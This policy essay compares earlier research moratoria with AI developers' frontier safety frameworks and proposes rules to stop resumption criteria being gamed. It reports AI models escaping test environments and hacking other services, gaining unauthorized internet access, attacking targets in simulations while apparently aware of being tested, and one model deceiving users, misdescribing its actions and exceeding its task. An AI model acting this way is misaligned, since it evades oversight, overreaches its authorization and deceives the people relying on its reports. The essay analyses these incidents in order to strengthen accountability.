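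Funders could also grant exceptions during the halt if the agency's head decided a project was urgently necessary for public health or national security. In November 2014 the government said the NIH had identified 18 projects that might be affected (U.S. Government, 2014). The NIH's director later put the number at 21 and said ten had received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, relaying a New York Times report. If these figures are right, nearly half the projects were allowed to proceed before the halt ended. Some may well have been urgent, but the agency that judged their urgency had also chosen to fund them.

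### How the new review worked

The health department ended the halt for its own research in December 2017, when it introduced a review of projects expected to create especially dangerous pathogens. The rules were narrower than the advisory board had recommended. The board wanted reviewers to examine any study likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It said vaccine development and disease surveillance would not usually fall into this category, but the White House's guidance exempted them altogether. The health department then described the guidance's principles as criteria for reviewers to "consider", so a project may not have had to satisfy all of them. Epstein says nobody knows whether this wording changed any decisions.

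The department reviewed only four projects in about seven years. ASPR, its emergency preparedness office, gives the results on its *Research Reviews* page. The reviewers approved, with changes, two of the projects halted in 2014, and the NIH released the money in 2019. They rejected the parts of the other two projects that would have involved enhanced pathogens. Reason (2025) writes that the panel allowed almost all of the few experiments it saw, but this seems unfair to the reviewers, who refused the most dangerous work in two of the four projects.

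The weakness was probably in how funding agencies chose which projects to send for review. They had to refer research that was "reasonably anticipated" to create an enhanced pathogen, but *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the US health department had no standard for what that phrase meant. In a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition, but if they understood it, most of this research was escaping review.

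The best-known dispute concerned NIH-funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that neither the halt nor the later review applied to this work, but told the researchers to stop if a modified virus grew more than ten times as much as the original. Epstein thinks the rules were subjective enough to allow this decision. The NIH says the viruses in the project were too genetically different to have produced the one that caused COVID-19, and there is still no definitive evidence on whether the pandemic began in a laboratory.

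The argument eventually led to a much stricter halt. In July 2026, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (Bhattacharya, 2026) announced a ban on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Projects that the NIH paused in 2025 will stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. An independent body will review research that may fall under the ban. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The pandemic probably did more than the weak review to cause the ban. Still, researchers might have defended their work more easily if an independent panel had examined more of it. AI companies have a similar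 interest in being assessed by a body the public trusts.

### Recombinant DNA

The halt on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s also ended with scientists judging their own work, but this restart appears to have been right. Researchers had learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours. They wanted these experiments to wait until researchers had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new organisms from spreading. Researchers could therefore restart without fully understanding the danger if they could contain it.

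In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk, while the most dangerous should still wait. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. No reliable strain existed yet, and one laboratory spent much of the next year developing one. The NIH issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment and a list of banned experiments. The containment condition was at least partly met by then, but scientists still knew little about the hazards.

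Almost all the judges at Asilomar had an interest in restarting the research, and the NIH funded it, so critics could have made the same complaint they later made about the flu moratorium. However, a group with less of a stake in restarting reached a similar conclusion. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of local residents to examine them. After hearing from scientists on both sides for months, the board recommended in early 1977 that the work continue with a few extra precautions. The board's recommendation is better evidence than the scientists' own confidence that the Asilomar judgement was reasonable.

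Researchers then tested some of their fears. Under the strictest containment, one team put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The team reported in 1979 that the viral DNA in bacteria was far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began to relax its guidelines around then, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only simple precautions. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that scientists had done countless experiments since Asilomar without a reported incident. Diabetics had been using human insulin made by modified bacteria since 1982.

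Researchers sensibly restarted under strict rules and relaxed them as evidence arrived. But if the hazards were small all along, a careless decision to restart would have turned out just as well. The commercial pressure was also much weaker than it would be for AI. Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, was founded only in 1976, after Asilomar. By the time the NIH relaxed its rules, companies had money at stake, though the evidence also supported relaxing them. And researchers could test a suspect organism in a sealed laboratory with a few mice, whereas AI developers have no comparably safe way to find out how a much more capable model would behave.

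### Deepwater drilling

The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers, and oil flowed from the damaged well for 87 days. In May the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. Oil service companies sued, and a judge blocked the order in June. The department issued a new one in July, which would last until November 30 unless Interior Secretary Ken Salazar was satisfied sooner with progress on drilling safety, on ways to contain a blown-out well in deep water, and on capacity to clean up a large spill.

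Oil companies were paying for idle rigs, and government economists estimated that the halt would temporarily eliminate 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Senator Mary Landrieu of Louisiana blocked the president's nominee for budget director to press for an end to the halt. The department's inspector general found that White House edits to a safety report had wrongly implied that outside engineers supported the six-month halt.

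Salazar lifted the halt on October 12, seven weeks early. By then the department had issued new rules on well design, cementing and testing, and workers had permanently sealed the well, which freed equipment to respond to another spill. But investigators did not yet know why the blowout preventer, a set of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, had failed. They had recovered it from the seabed only in September, and the engineers who examined it reported in March 2011. As with the confirmatory drug trials, the remaining work went slowly once the halt was over. The department did not finish a major rule on blowout preventers until 2016, and it relaxed parts of it in 2019.

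Drilling did not restart as soon as the halt officially ended, however. Companies still needed a permit for each well, and the department would not grant one until they showed that they had the equipment to contain a deepwater blowout. On February 28, 2011, after groups of oil companies had put such equipment together, the department issued the first permit for the kind of drilling it had halted, which let Noble Energy resume work on a well it had suspended the previous June. So Salazar gave in to pressure on the date, or at least acted early, but the department still enforced one of the most important conditions. It was able to because officials could inspect the equipment and compare its capacity with the flow expected from a particular well. A government could require a similar permit for each large AI training run after a general halt ended, but it would first need a safety measure that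 its officials could check as directly.

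## How have AI companies applied their own conditions for stopping and restarting?

OpenAI paused some of the training of its most capable models twice between July and October 2026, and in September it cancelled the release of a model that had done badly in alignment tests. Each time, the company set the conditions, relied mainly on its own tests and decided when to go ahead. It needed nobody's permission to resume training, whereas oil companies needed a permit to resume drilling in deep water.

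Since 2023, frontier developers have published policies on when they would stop development. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies tend to include a promise to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the company has safeguards for them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

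This is a weak resumption criterion, because OpenAI could satisfy it by writing the standard. A separate passage requires safeguards that reduce the risk enough during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisory group may consult outside experts but doesn't have to.

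### Astra's slowdown and release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, along with four other services. OpenAI stopped some of its research and restored it job by job. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and that it voluntarily told the White House.

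OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

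OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model, but it slowed development of Astra instead. Some Astra training continued because it met new, stricter security rules, while a significant number of other jobs waited until they could meet them. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had not yet decided that Astra was Critical, and that it had specified new safeguards, as the rule requires. But a rule that lets the company keep training while it writes the standard is much looser than the word "halt" suggests.

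On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, its first model to reach that level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing the slowdown. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had by then significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyberattacks. OpenAI had also made a reasonable argument in August for not waiting longer, which was that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

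OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, 11 days after it first suspected that Astra might be Critical, it said the update was still to come. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the paused work had to meet a tougher security standard before it could restart. OpenAI was therefore raising its requirements, but it was writing them while a model that needed them was nearly ready for sale.

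Outsiders could test GPT-6 Astra once it was public. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a September 28 report by the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had stated were real. OpenAI may have known about this behaviour and judged its protections good enough.

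### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20, after its monitors caught a research model with internet access it was not supposed to have. The company restarted on October 1, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). This pause went further than any rule OpenAI had published. In August, the company had said staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, but not that they should stop all frontier training.

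OpenAI had not published a condition for restarting either. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company strengthened its defences and then had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed. The company explained this publicly on October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then the training had been running for 22 days, so an outside expert who thought the test inadequate could only have asked OpenAI to stop again.

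A live attack is harder to game than a fixed test, but the number of flaws attackers find is a poor guide to how many remain. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and a second team, working separately, finds 15, ten of them the same. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 of them, leaving about five. If only three flaws were the same, the same method would suggest a total of about 100, with 68 still to find. Outsiders would need each team's count and the overlap to judge whether OpenAI had tested for long enough. Even then, the estimate could be too low, because teams built from the same AI model would tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones.

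METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had separately reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, and on October 22 they reported several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that they had not verified the repairs. Even outsiders with unusual access therefore had to take the company's word on whether it had fixed what they found. Their review was separate from the October restart, so it doesn't show that the restart was unsafe. Access has improved a little since November, when METR and three other organisations began the assessments described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

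### The model that failed

While training was paused, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to replace the model it had released on September 3. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its task and authorization, or for how it described its work to users. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model went beyond what people had asked without asking for further directions.

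The threshold was not public. Deception is not one of the three capabilities tracked under OpenAI's framework. Under the framework, OpenAI might consider deception when arguing that a model is safe enough, in which case the model should show "sufficiently minimal indications" of it, but the company decides how much is too much. OpenAI promises to publish results only for major releases, so the public may learn least about the models that fail.

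Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on these faults. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, and presumably shares that base. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but a second attempt can also succeed by luck or by training to the test. Outsiders would need the results for both versions, and for any in between, to tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem or only improved the score.

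EconoTimes describes the process OpenAI set out on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse. The process makes the sequence of decisions clearer, but OpenAI still decides what counts as a pass.

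| Decision by OpenAI | Condition public beforehand? | Who tested | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Astra's development, August 7 | Yes, but as a halt | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI's statements |
| Release GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | In general terms | Mainly OpenAI | The model, after release |
| Pause frontier training, September 20 | No | OpenAI's monitors | OpenAI's later account |
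| Restart, October 1 | No | OpenAI's AI agents | An explanation 22 days later |
| Cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | No pass mark | OpenAI | Very little, since the model stayed private |
| Release GPT-6.2 Astra, November | In general terms | OpenAI and some outside parties | The model, after release |

### How the written promises changed

OpenAI changed its commitment to stop development before the commitment had ever applied. Under the first version of its framework, from December 2023, a model could be "developed further" only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI can continue developing a Critical model once it has specified suitable safeguards and judges that they reduce the risk enough. OpenAI judged its own compliance under both versions, so the practical difference may be small, but the earlier rule left it less room for interpretation.

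The 2025 version also lets OpenAI "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release would raise the risk to everyone, and OpenAI's own safeguards could then do less to reduce it. Before lowering its requirements, the company must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

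These conditions stop companies from repeatedly undercutting one another, but they could still lead careful companies to lower their safeguards towards those of the least careful one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60% and remain the more protective of the two, even though 40% of attempts would succeed instead of 1%. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, since some people who would never have used the rival's model would use OpenAI's. But OpenAI would also decide whether that condition was met. It did not cite the clause when it explained the August slowdown, and its requirements were becoming stricter at the time.

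Anthropic's changes are more striking because its original promise was clearer. Announcing its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, Anthropic said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The company hoped this requirement would push it to solve safety problems in order to "unlock further scaling", which is almost exactly how a research milestone is meant to work. In October 2024 it added a clause about competitors much like the one OpenAI adopted the following year.

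In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for a more dangerous class of models. The standard no longer had to cover theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handle a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. About a week later, it announced that it was applying the standard to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Few organisations can protect their secrets from a determined insider, so the narrower standard may have been the only realistic one. But because Anthropic changed the standard days before declaring that it met it, it is hard for outsiders to know whether the company would have met the original.

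The third version of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what others did. Anthropic said it would instead delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on the risks from its models. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

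That argument may be correct, and a promise that would do harm is not worth keeping. But any company that isn't clearly in the lead can use the argument, and when the leaders are only a few months apart, each can plausibly say it isn't clearly ahead. The new condition might therefore never apply. Later in 2026, Anthropic still chose to delay training its next model, so giving up the promise evidently didn't stop the company from holding back, but it did make it harder for others to predict when the company would do so.

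California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish any significant change to their safety frameworks within 30 days, with a justification, but doesn't require them to get anyone's approval. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework would remain the basis of its approach and include practices that go beyond what the law requires.

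OpenAI's next promise to halt, at the Critical level for self-improvement, could be the hardest to keep. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High, one level below Critical. Under the 2025 framework, a model becomes Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if for several months it has cut the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks. Three months at that speed would produce about three generations of models. If OpenAI relied on the second criterion, it would recognise the danger only after most of that progress had happened. It would then have to stop when its research was moving fastest and a pause would set it back the most.

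### Do the conditions bind?

OpenAI's restraint was expensive, which is the best evidence that its conditions mean something, since a company that only wanted to look careful could surely have done so for less money. It says that its new security rules brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. It had to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson considers the suspicion that this was a publicity stunt and points out that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns.

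But OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorized activity by its AI agents, according to Reuters, and in November the state of California sued it over at least 80 incidents. These problems might have led it to stop training even without a safety framework. The framework called for only one of the two pauses, Astra's, and OpenAI did not follow that rule exactly. The September pause and the cancelled release were based on standards that nobody outside the company had seen.

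The record is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes stop when stopping puts it at a disadvantage, but much weaker evidence that its written conditions force it to. The difference matters in a long halt because the people who ran OpenAI in September, even if they sincerely wanted to be careful, could come under more pressure or be replaced by people with different views. A written condition is useful mainly if it still constrains the company after such changes.

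OpenAI's decision to reject GPT-6.1 Astra is also more credible than its later decision to approve GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI lost money by rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had little reason to do so unless it believed the test results. It gained by approving GPT-6.2 Astra, so the approval is much weaker evidence that the model was safe. The earlier failure makes the later pass somewhat more believable because it shows that a model can fail OpenAI's tests, but it doesn't show whether the pass mark is high enough.

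Jackson, writing for the AI news site Transformer, thinks OpenAI was right to cancel the model but that no private company should make such decisions. There are reasons to doubt OpenAI in particular, because it has repeatedly failed to secure its own systems and was slow to disclose an incident involving Australian government medical data. But every company profits from having the best model on the market, and a competitor may take advantage when one holds back. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies can release them.

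A reader of the article objects that only the company that made the model can decide not to release it. Few would dispute a company's right to withhold its own model, but its power to approve a release on its own is a problem. A regulator could take over that approval power and leave companies free to withhold their models, although it would need enough expertise to use the power well. The White House accord of September 2026 instead leaves the final decision with the companies.

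Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, expect AI companies to drift in the way Diane Vaughan described at NASA. They examine Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Operators at the plant had improvised around minor faults for years, until a combination of faults they had not trained for led to a partial meltdown.

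From these cases and earlier research, Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms: commercial pressure that shifts the burden of proof onto people who want to wait, false assurance from past success, warnings that get lost between departments, and regulators who grow too close to companies. They argue that all four are already present in AI, where companies write, apply and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them. A company could therefore complete every step of its own process and still be heading for a disaster.

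They chose the three cases because investigators had documented them unusually well, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how drift happens but not how often it ends in disaster. OpenAI's behaviour in September also fits the theory badly. When its staff noticed that a model had limited internet access, they stopped training for 11 days instead of explaining the access away. NASA's managers should have responded to damaged seals in the same way. In August, OpenAI also extended monitoring to work it had previously left unmonitored.

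But the theory is about what happens after many such incidents, and OpenAI has had many in a short time. If the fifth or tenth leads to a shorter pause than the first, on the grounds that nothing terrible followed the earlier ones, Barkett and colleagues will look right. They recommend letting safety staff delay a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. OpenAI's framework does not give its Safety Advisory Group that power, since the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

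### Repairs, product tests and research milestones

These events are only partial evidence about how companies would treat a research milestone. The October restart depended on repairing security flaws, and engineers can test a repair by repeating an attack that used to work. The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra concerned one finished product, which OpenAI could compare with the version already on sale. A research milestone would have to support a more general conclusion, for instance that a training method will keep working on future models, so companies would have more room to argue about whether they had reached it.

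The pressure was also lighter than it would be during a general halt. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, and it knew in September that it might be training again within weeks. A company that had been waiting for two years, with investors to repay, would have much more reason to interpret the evidence in its own favor.

OpenAI came closest to setting a research milestone in August, when it said it would hold back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study how its models behaved, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This is a sensible approach to a risky experiment, but OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough, what result would make it abandon the run, or who outside the company would see the findings. If it went ahead, outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had become convincing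 or the company had simply decided that it had waited long enough.

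## Which rules would keep resumption criteria honest?

Requiring a developer to state its standard of evidence before the research starts is the simplest way to stop it from setting that standard afterwards. A government could add about ten other rules, each making it harder to declare a milestone early, narrow the test, or fund only the researchers likely to report success. Companies could probably get around any one of these rules used alone.

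### Fixing the test in advance

To register a criterion, a developer files a public document before the research begins. The document states the claim, the models and tests, the number of runs, the analysis and the result that would count as a pass. The judge then relies only on that analysis. The developer can't announce success halfway through, or swap a hard test for an easy one after seeing the results.

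The best-known evidence comes from heart medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US government's heart institute. Researchers had registered none of the 30 trials published before 2000 in advance, and 17 of those (57%) showed a benefit on the main outcome. They registered all 25 of the later trials, and only two (8%) showed a benefit.

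Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials could have looked successful, close to the earlier rate. Kaplan and Irvin also considered other explanations, but the later trials were no more likely to compare a treatment with another effective treatment instead of a placebo. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25, which should have made positive results more likely.

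Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that comparing two periods can't prove that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less room to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The results for deaths also suggest that something else had changed. Five of the earlier trials found that treatment reduced deaths, and at most one of the later ones did. Registration should have made little difference to these results because researchers can't easily redefine death, but the numbers are too small to conclude much from.

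Researchers have also got round registration, either by not registering their trials or by editing the entry later. *Registration of published randomized trials*, which combines 19 studies, estimates that only 52% of trials published in 2015 had any registration, up from 25% in 2005. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that many researchers changed their main outcome after the trial's listed start or completion date, and that such changes were associated with statistically significant results.

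A judge of AI milestones could enforce registration more easily than medical journals can, by refusing to consider anything unregistered. But a developer could also privately try out tests before registering one, which is hard to do in medicine. A heart trial needs thousands of patients and several years, so nobody can run it privately first. An alignment test may take only a weekend, so a developer could run 50 versions in private, register the one that its model passed, and then pass it again in public. Registration therefore does little unless the official test is new to the developer.

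### Counting every attempt

A cap on attempts makes it harder for a developer to pass a test by luck. A judge could allow each method two official attempts a year and require the developer to report every earlier run of the same or a similar test. This mainly prevents developers from declaring a milestone met too early.

Reporting rules tend to fail when nobody loses anything by ignoring them. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that the share of completed trials in the US registry with posted results was 36% for 2007, the year the registry opened its results database, and between about 9% and 25% for earlier years. The FDA got much fuller records from antidepressant makers because they needed its approval. AI developers would likewise need a judge to pass their milestones before they could resume scaling, and the judge could cancel a pass if an unreported run later came to light.

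Somebody would still have to find the unreported runs. Embedded evaluators might see them, but a test uses so much less computing power than training that it could easily go unnoticed. A company could also fund ten outside teams and let each use its own two attempts, so the cap on attempts should apply to the method, whoever tests it.

A fee for each attempt would help too, because the deterrence condition is hard to meet when tests are cheap. If a restart is worth $20 billion, a $100 million fee would make bluffing unprofitable at any false-pass rate below 0.5%, even if the test cost nothing.

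### Should the test be secret?

If developers don't know what a test will cover, they have to prepare for everything. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended this approach for civil service examinations in 1830. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when it succeeds. In their model, only the worker knows which of two tasks is easier. If the employer announces how much each task will count, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. If the employer instead lets chance decide which task will count more, a worker who dislikes risk does a fair amount of both.

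Secrecy makes people want more pay for taking on the extra risk. It also fails if the worker doesn't mind risk enough, which could be a problem for research milestones. In the earlier example, a company has 100 safety researchers, and its progress on each of two jobs equals the square root of the number of people doing it. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the test covers honesty in conversation or sabotage during long tasks. If the pass mark is 7, the company can put 50 people on each job, reach 7.1 on both and be sure to pass. If the pass mark is 9, it needs 81 people on one job and can't reach the mark on both. Its best plan is then to neglect one job completely, which gives it an even chance of restarting. A high pass mark on a random test can therefore produce the lopsided research that the randomness was supposed to prevent. Testing both jobs would avoid this.

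American bank regulators have argued about secret tests for a decade. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in an imaginary recession. Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold to absorb losses. The Fed used to keep many details of its models secret. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes a 2016 statement by Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, that "full disclosure would permit firms to game the system", by taking risks that the models measure badly.

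Banks wanted to see the Fed's stress-test models, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish the models and invite comments on them every year. Barr (2025), a governor who dissented, gave ten objections in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*. He warned that banks could buy riskier assets where the models underestimate the danger, or make their accounts look safer for the test. He also expected banks to comment mostly on the parts that were too harsh and ignore those that were too lenient, which would make the test easier over time. And the Fed couldn't take the information back if disclosure turned out to be a mistake.

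Barr calculated that the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have made the 2024 or 2025 results look about $115 billion better. The Fed expected a change to another model to offset most of this. In February 2026, Barr complained in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the comment process was already causing stagnation, because the Fed had proposed to freeze banks' capital requirements at outdated levels.

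There are also good arguments for disclosure. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Miran (2025), another governor, expected public criticism to improve the test and increase trust in the regulator. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, calls worries about gaming "misplaced or significantly overstated". Leitner and Williams (2023) found a more neutral reason in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, the research behind the 2020 summary of the same name. Banks that don't know the model may avoid investments that would benefit society because they fear failing the test. The regulator can reduce this fear by making the test easier, but in some conditions partial disclosure is better. AI developers might similarly drop a promising but unusual safety method if they couldn't tell how it would affect their results on a secret test.

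The Fed adopted the changes in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It is too early to know whether banks will game the published models.

For a research milestone, the judge could publish the subjects a test may cover but keep the questions secret, as examiners do with a syllabus. After each test, the judge would retire the questions and publish them so that critics could look for flaws. This makes it much harder to narrow the test. It would fail if questions leaked or if developers could retry until they got easy ones. American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks* reports that Barr would prefer to separate the stress test from the capital requirement entirely, which would remove much of the reason to game it. A resumption decision has to depend on some criterion, but the judge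 could also run a few tests that don't count and check whether their results agree with those that do.

### Several measures, each able to block

A developer that has to pass several different tests can't rely on a flaw in one. A worthless method with a 5% chance of passing each of three independent tests would pass all three about once in 8,000 tries. But a working method with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all three only 51% of the time, so the judge would also reject many good methods.

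Each test has to be able to block a restart by itself, because averaging would let a good result hide a bad one. The Fed's new stress-test rules use the worst result in one place and an average in another. Bao reports in the Chinese news article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* that banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's results over two years when it sets the capital requirement. That should make requirements steadier, but if a bank became much riskier, its requirement would at first reflect only half of the change.

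Vetoes don't help against a trick that works on every test. Developers would also have reason to recommend tests that sounded different but measured nearly the same thing. The judge should choose tests that use different kinds of evidence, such as a model's behaviour, its internal workings and its training records.

### Paying people to prove the claim wrong

Selective funding leaves sceptics without money, so a direct remedy is to pay them. After a developer claims a milestone, a public body could offer a large reward to anyone who shows that the method fails. Suppose a team spends $1 million trying to break the method and has a 10% chance of succeeding if the method is bad. If the team thinks the method is as likely to be good as bad, it needs a reward of about $20 million to break even on average. Twenty such teams working independently would together have an 88% chance of exposing a bad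 method.

Cryptographers have for decades tested encryption methods by letting anyone try to break them. In 2017, researchers submitted a method called SIKE to a US government competition for codes that quantum computers couldn't break. Microsoft, whose staff had helped to design it, offered up to $50,000 for breaking small versions. SIKE survived several rounds of public scrutiny, but in 2022 two researchers in Belgium found an attack that broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. They found it before SIKE became a standard, but nearly five years after it was submitted, so a few months without a successful attack would be weak evidence that an alignment method works.

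A company could defeat this rule by limiting access to its models, hiring the best critics under confidentiality agreements, or arguing that each failure fell outside its original claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, which would make critics harder to intimidate. The registered criterion should also define in advance what counts as a refutation.

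### Publishing the research itself

Supporters of Plan A would go much further. A METR employee, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls "total research transparency" the plan's main mechanism. Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see and run any experiment that researcher could run. Companies would still protect their models' weights and their customers' data.

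The argument for open research draws on METR's experience of assessing companies for its Frontier Risk Report. METR had to justify in advance why each piece of information mattered to the risk of misalignment. It therefore couldn't ask open-ended questions, such as how a company trains its models, and had little chance of discovering a problem it hadn't already thought of. Companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. With open research, outsiders could investigate without knowing in advance what problem they might find. Researchers at competing companies would have the skill and the motive to point out a false claim.

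This would make all three kinds of manipulation harder, including selective funding, because an unfunded critic could rerun the experiment. But Planned Obsolescence concedes that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China, and it expects governments will probably have to settle for outside audits. Publishing methods for training powerful models would also help any developer who ignored the halt. A government might start by requiring companies to publish only the safety research they rely on when claiming a milestone, though companies would then have an incentive to classify awkward findings as something other than safety research.

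### Who pays the judge, and who has to prove what?

A common fund, like the one that paid the more honest auditors in Gujarat, could pay the judges of AI milestones and some of the researchers whose evidence they use. This would reduce selective funding and make judges less dependent on any one company, but they would still depend on the industry. If the money came from a yearly levy on AI companies and a long halt hurt their income, the fund could shrink, giving judges a financial reason to end the halt. A government could avoid this by collecting several years of the levy in advance. Even then, judges might hope for jobs in the industry.

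The burden of proof decides whether scaling resumes when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is in alignment research. If critics have to show that scaling is dangerous, the developer can resume by default and gains from withholding information. Requiring the developer to show that scaling is safe, as drug regulators require of manufacturers, gives it a reason to produce evidence and makes it harder to declare the criteria met too early.

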